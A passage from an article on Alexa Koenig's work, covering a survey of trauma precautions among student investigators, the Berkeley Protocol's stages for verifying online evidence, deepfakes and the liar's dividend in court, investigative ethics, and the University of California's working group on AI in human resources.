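The article appeared the same year as *Graphic*, the book in which Koenig and Lampros apply the Lab's lessons to anyone who comes across distressing material online. They argue that people can look at terrible things more safely if they control what they see, have a reason for looking and can talk to others about it. Koenig told Parker that their advice built on other people's work, particularly Dubberley's. Much of the support for it is practical experience, which is useful for deciding what to try but can't show how much harm each precaution prevents.

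Koenig and Lampros had already taken part in a more systematic attempt to examine the precautions, *Safer Viewing* (Baker, Stover and colleagues, 2020). Its survey went to about 160 students at Berkeley and the five other universities in the Digital Verification Corps, and 33 replied, 26 of them from Berkeley. Thirty said they limited sound, 29 said they limited their exposure to graphic images, and 32 said they talked to fellow students about the work. Some precautions interfered with the work, however, because an investigator may need the audio for context or the full-size picture to identify a landmark.

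The rules about time and place were harder to follow. Fifteen students worked late at night, and 13 worked in their bedrooms, including one who lived in a single room and had no alternative. At least six of those 13 must have been at Berkeley, since only seven respondents came from elsewhere. Only two of the 33 had talked to a professional counsellor about the work. Many of the others said they did not need to, but one mentioned long waits for an appointment.

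Baker and colleagues asked which precautions students used and found helpful. They did not measure trauma, so the results can't show whether any precaution prevented it. The students who replied may also have been unusually concerned about their mental health. Three of the five researchers held senior posts at the Center. The survey is least informative about the search for meaning, an important theme in *Graphic*, because all 33 students said they reflected on the meaning of their work, which left nobody to compare them with. Baker and colleagues suggested that later studies follow investigators for months or years and measure PTSD and depression before and after they adopt the precautions.

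## The Berkeley Protocol and her views on deepfakes and AI

While the Lab trained students, Koenig was also working on written standards for others doing this kind of research. In the mid-2010s, lawyers around the world were calling her about videos and photographs they had received over encrypted messaging apps or found on YouTube and Facebook. She told Parker that they did not know how to download and store the files, label them so that colleagues could find them later, or check that they were authentic. ICC judges had already faulted prosecutors for relying on witnesses without corroboration. The callers had material that could provide that corroboration, but there was no agreed method for preparing it for use in court.

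People in the field also used the same words for different things. Koenig told CJR that journalists would call a video they found online "open source evidence", which upset the lawyers working with them, because to a lawyer evidence is what someone presents in court to prove a disputed fact. Many people called the whole field OSINT, short for open source intelligence, although they were often looking for leads or proof rather than intelligence to guide a decision. Many people without much training had also "suddenly jumped into the war criminal hunting game", according to the Lieber Institute's *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations*.

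### Writing the Protocol

Koenig, Stover and Lindsay Freeman, then the Center's senior legal researcher, formed the coordinating committee for the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). In the foreword, Stover and Michelle Bachelet, then head of the UN Human Rights Office, trace the project to the Center's 2009 technology workshop, though most work on the text came years later.

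Koenig described a three-day meeting of journalists, human rights workers, and ICC lawyers and investigators. She had set aside an hour or two on the first day to agree on some terms, but this took eight hours. A 2017 workshop in Bellagio, Italy, had the same broad theme. In 2019 the team held a workshop on ethics at the University of Essex and another on legal problems in The Hague. Koenig says they also interviewed about 150 people, while the foreword refers to more than 150 consultations with experts.

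One dispute was over false identities. Human rights researchers often use invented accounts to protect themselves online, but many journalism codes forbid reporters to misrepresent who they are, and the police have their own rules. The drafters accepted "virtual identities" for security but warned against using them to get into closed groups under false pretences. They also did not count any conversation with another internet user as open source investigation.

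The editorial committee included Richard Goldstone, a former chief prosecutor of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, and Michel de Smedt, who ran the ICC prosecutor's investigations division. The UN Human Rights Office does not name its own staff in such credits, so the list overstates Berkeley's share of the work. The Protocol was modeled on two earlier UN guides, the Minnesota Protocol on suspicious deaths and the Istanbul Protocol on documenting torture.

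### The six stages

Suppose an investigator wants to find out who shelled a market. Under the Protocol, the work has six stages:

1. **Online inquiry.** She searches for posts about the attack and monitors accounts likely to publish more. She records her search terms and which search engines she used, because different engines give different results.
2. **Preliminary assessment.** She decides whether a video is relevant, plausible and safe to download, and how likely it is to disappear. Graphic footage is often the most useful to a court and the first to break a platform's rules.
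3. **Collection.** She saves the video with, at a minimum, its web address, the page's underlying code and a dated capture of the whole page. She should also record a hash, a string of characters computed from the file. If anyone alters the file later, the string will no longer match.
4. **Preservation.** She locks away an untouched copy, works only on duplicates and logs everyone who handles the material.
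5. **Verification.** She checks whether the video is what its uploader says it is.
6. **Investigative analysis.** She works out what the material proves and what is still missing, which usually sends her back to searching.

Like Aronson and Piracés, the Berkeley Protocol encourages investigators to save posts before platforms delete them, but not to collect everything. It also warns that bulk downloads could include private information about people unconnected to the case. When a post seems likely to be deleted, it advises investigators to save the best copy they have and finish checking it afterwards.

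A hash proves only that a file has not changed since it was collected. It cannot show whether a video is deceptive, so verifying the content is very important.

### Three checks and a staged video

Verification has three parts. Technical analysis covers the file, including metadata such as the date of creation and sometimes the location. Platforms often strip this metadata out when someone uploads a video. Content analysis involves comparing what is visible with facts the investigator can establish independently. The investigator can check buildings against satellite images, the sky against weather records, and the length of shadows against the supposed time of day. Source analysis covers who posted the item, what else they have posted and whether they have a stake in the story.

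Koenig's favourite illustration of the last of these seems to be "Syrian Hero Boy", a video that appeared to show a boy rescuing a girl under fire in Syria. Several news organisations ran it. A film director had staged it in Malta on the set of *Gladiator* and put it on YouTube anonymously. He later said he thought the Western world was paying too little attention to Syrians' suffering.

A technical check might not have exposed him, because a camera had recorded real children and an uploaded copy may carry little useful metadata. Content analysis had a better chance. An investigator could have tried to match the buildings to a Syrian town, though failing to find a match would have proved little because Syria had so many ruined streets. According to Koenig, the outlets that rejected the video did so because they knew too little about who had posted it and why. Under the Protocol, an unknown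 author does not generally rule material out, because an investigator can authenticate it in other ways. Those other ways were weak here, which should have been enough to stop publication.

Genuine footage can mislead too. After the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, the Associated Press cited an Al Jazeera video that seemed to show a rocket launch from inside Gaza. Further videos then suggested that those rockets had nothing to do with the explosion, and the agency issued a retraction. The Berkeley Protocol calls for "external corroboration", meaning support from outside the item itself, and here the other videos counted against the initial interpretation.

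### Why it names no tools

The Protocol does not recommend any software or give instructions for any platform. Koenig said that naming Facebook, Twitter or particular download tools would have made the text obsolete by the time it was finished. Twitter did change its name three years after publication.

Nobody can run an investigation from the Protocol alone. Each team still has to write its own operating procedures, covering which tools it will use to download, preserve and analyse material and how its members will hide their identities while searching. The annexes contain templates for an investigation plan and a risk assessment, and questions to ask about new software. The Center has helped some organisations write the rest. Leaving teams to write their own procedures suits the ICC or a large charity better than a small group of volunteers.

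The Protocol is guidance, so whether an investigator followed it does not determine whether a court admits the evidence. Common standards are still useful because someone who saves a video for a report cannot know which court may eventually consider it. A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar had already shown this. It drew partly on online material and had instructions to pass its information to a new UN body that was preparing criminal cases. The Gambia also relied on the mission's reports when it brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice.

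The UN Human Rights Office has continued to promote the Protocol. In May 2026 it supported a two-hour briefing for staff of the National Human Rights Commission of Thailand, according to the commission's summary (2026). In Britain, Counsel's *Can't believe your eyes* cites the Protocol and urges judges and lawyers to question the source, content and technical aspects of digital evidence. This training and professional advice show that the method has spread, but not that it has changed a verdict.

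### Deepfakes and the liar's dividend

The Protocol's cover is a deepfake satellite image that the computer scientist Ahmed Elgamal made with AI. When Parker asked Koenig in early 2023 whether deepfakes threatened the reliability of open source evidence, she answered "Yes and no."

Koenig thought the biggest risk, "at least currently", was the liar's dividend, the advantage a wrongdoer gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. She also worried about shallow fakes, which are real material given a false context or altered by simple editing. Counsel gives the example of a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that someone slowed down to make her seem drunk. Koenig's answer to all of these was to examine the technical data, the content and the source together, so that a fake that passed one check might fail another. She took some hope from the people working on technical and regulatory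 remedies, though she called the contest "a bit of an arms race".

The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney described the liar's dividend in 2018. Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* (2024) offers some evidence about how well it works in court. It reports research by WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, and the TRUE project, which studies trust in footage from people's own devices. The TRUE researchers reviewed international and domestic cases and found that lawyers attacked such footage in many ways but seldom suggested that AI had generated it.

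Russia tried something similar at the European Court of Human Rights. Ukraine and the Netherlands had relied on a photograph of a Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, which helped place his unit at a site of artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. Two versions existed, one with a number on the tank behind him and one without. Russia cited this difference and a faint halo around the soldier as signs of fakery. Tarasov himself had replaced the picture on his profile with the edited version. In 2022 the judges found that Russia's claim of "potential" fakery fell well short of showing that anyone had fabricated the photograph.

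So the liar's dividend looks smaller in court than in politics, where nobody has to back up the accusation that a video is fake. But a review of cases cannot count the videos that lawyers left out for fear of a fight over authenticity, and this one covers the years before AI video became very convincing.

### Does layered verification still work?

In *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* (2024), Koenig still recommended the same three checks, and she listed wholly AI-generated material among the things investigators must catch. She has also discussed generative AI and court evidence on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, whose host, Alix Dunn, sat on the Protocol's editorial committee. In 2025 she suggested that AI could help investigators find evidence, but her suggestion did not extend to verifying it.

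The technology has improved greatly since 2023. Georgia Edwards, Zuzanna Wojciak and shirin anlen of WITNESS describe the problem in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. Their main example is a video that Iranian state media circulated in June 2025, apparently security-camera footage of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajrish. Fact-checkers matched the buildings to a real location and declared the video genuine. Specialists in AI detection suspected that it had been manipulated with AI, because they noticed patches of blur and thought the blast affected motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. The disagreement remained unresolved.

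Nobody disputed that the strike had happened. Edwards and her colleagues argue that investigators have tended to confuse evidence that an event took place at a certain spot with evidence that a particular video is a true recording of it. Matching landmarks is good evidence of the first but increasingly poor evidence of the second. When they wrote, in late 2025 or soon after, video generators were still poor at reproducing a real place in consistent detail, but Edwards and her colleagues did not expect this to last.

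Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat thinks the core investigative techniques remain valid, but that AI adds to the workload and means investigators need more evidence before they publish. Malachy Browne, who co-founded The New York Times's visual investigations team, said in the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’s Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations* that he expects checking video and audio to become "extremely challenging". Yvonne McDermott Rees, a law professor who has often written with Koenig, pointed out in *How courts deal with deepfakes and AI?* (2026) that manipulation has always been around, even if the judges' task is getting more complex. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton's CITP, warns journalists not to treat detection software as a definitive judge of "real" or "fake".

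Koenig's position holds up fairly well against this, but it needs an amendment, because several checks are safer than one only if they tend to fail separately. Someone who adds an explosion to a real photograph of a street may get the buildings, shadows and weather right, and can forge the metadata as well. The content and technical checks would then fail together. A second camera angle, a satellite image taken the next day or a witness is much harder to fake, so verification now depends more on outside corroboration and on knowing the source. The source can be hard to identify, though, because people who film atrocities often have good reasons to stay anonymous.

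### Safety, accuracy and dignity

Koenig's 2024 essay on ethics is about conflicts of this kind. She advises investigators facing a dilemma to ask what the law allows, then what their profession's code of ethics requires. If the code doesn't address the dilemma, they should weigh their options against safety, accuracy and dignity, three values that came out of the ethics workshop for the Protocol.

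Safety covers everyone the work might affect, including suspects and their families. Publishing the exact spot where someone filmed a crime lets others check the finding, but it may also lead the perpetrators to that person. Accuracy requires investigators to try to disprove their own theories and to be careful about investigating in public. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur sleuths on Reddit wrongly identified a missing man as one of the bombers, which greatly distressed his family.

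Koenig has criticised online appeals to identify rapists. In an example about dignity that she gave CJR, a journalist had published stills from a video of an attack, some showing the woman's naked body. The publication removed some of the stills after objections. Koenig argued that a video already being public does not mean that anyone should spread it further or that the victim has agreed.

These tests expose conflicts better than they resolve them. Koenig tells investigators to prioritise the safety of everyone concerned. That advice is clear enough when they must choose between publishing coordinates and protecting a witness, but it helps less when naming a violent man would endanger his relatives and not naming him would endanger his next victim.

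### Whose abuses go unrecorded

Koenig has also studied whose suffering reaches the internet, working with McDermott Rees and Daragh Murray, a human rights scholar who took part in the ethics workshop while at Essex. In 2021 the three published *Open Source Information's Blind Spot*, an article about human and machine bias in international criminal investigations. Murray and Koenig had earlier edited *Digital Witness*, a handbook on open source methods, with Dubberley. Oxford University Press published it at about the same time as the Protocol, which relies heavily on Yvonne Ng's chapter in the handbook for its advice on preserving files. By early 2023 Koenig and her colleagues were starting on the next edition.

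The Protocol gives several examples of the gap. A woman who shares a phone with male relatives may not post about sexual violence. Attackers also often commit it in private, whereas anyone on the street can film an eviction. A search for reports of rape will mostly find attacks on women of reproductive age by men other than their husbands, and will tend to miss male victims, older women and rape within marriage. Poverty, language and poor rural connections keep other people offline.

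The Berkeley Protocol therefore recommends that investigators begin with a "digital landscape assessment", a study of who in the area uses which platforms and devices, and who does not. This can keep a team from assuming that a place is safe because few people there post about abuses. Some crimes are never filmed, so investigators will still have to go and talk to people about them.

### The University of California's working group on AI

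Koenig has also worked on the university's own use of AI. In August 2020, the University of California set up a working group of 32 faculty and staff from its ten campuses to propose rules for AI in its services, but not in academic research. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on AI's risks, was one of its three co-chairs. Koenig co-chaired the human resources subcommittee with Mark Cianca, then the university's interim chief information officer, according to the University of California's *Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

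The university had more than 185,000 employees, and some of its recruiters were already using AI to look for candidates on sites such as LinkedIn. In the group's final report, the University of California (2021) says this has enormous potential and enormous risk. Software might find good people whom recruiters usually overlook, or it might favour graduates of elite universities because past recruiters had. It could also miss people who stayed off social media to protect their privacy or lacked reliable internet access. The subcommittee found that most studies of the effects on under-represented candidates were too small to trust.

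Its members generally wanted AI to handle routine tasks, such as removing names from CVs, and not to judge candidates. They noted that even anonymous CVs could sometimes work against diversity. On pay, they thought AI might help to detect unfair differences but had yet to prove much good at removing them, so the university should run a pilot first. The subcommittee made four recommendations:

- include employees at every stage, from deciding whether to automate a task to repairing any harm
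- create a formal review process for each potential new use of AI
- set up a website or similar channel where staff could learn about these systems and respond
- do more research before drawing up a full plan for AI in human resources

The final report appeared in October 2021, and the university's president, Michael Drake, adopted the working group's overall recommendations. According to Carolyn McMillan of the university's newsroom, the university planned to build the group's eight principles, which include transparency, fairness and accountability, into how it buys and oversees AI. It would also set up councils on each campus, assess the risks of AI tools before and after buying them, and list the tools in a public database. Brandie Nonnecke, another co-chair, said the database should cover AI that posed more than a moderate risk to people's rights.

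The campus councils matched the proposal from Koenig and Cianca's subcommittee most closely, since the group had wanted such councils to review AI tools for human resources and consult the employees affected. The university did not specifically promise in its four steps to give employees a say at every stage.
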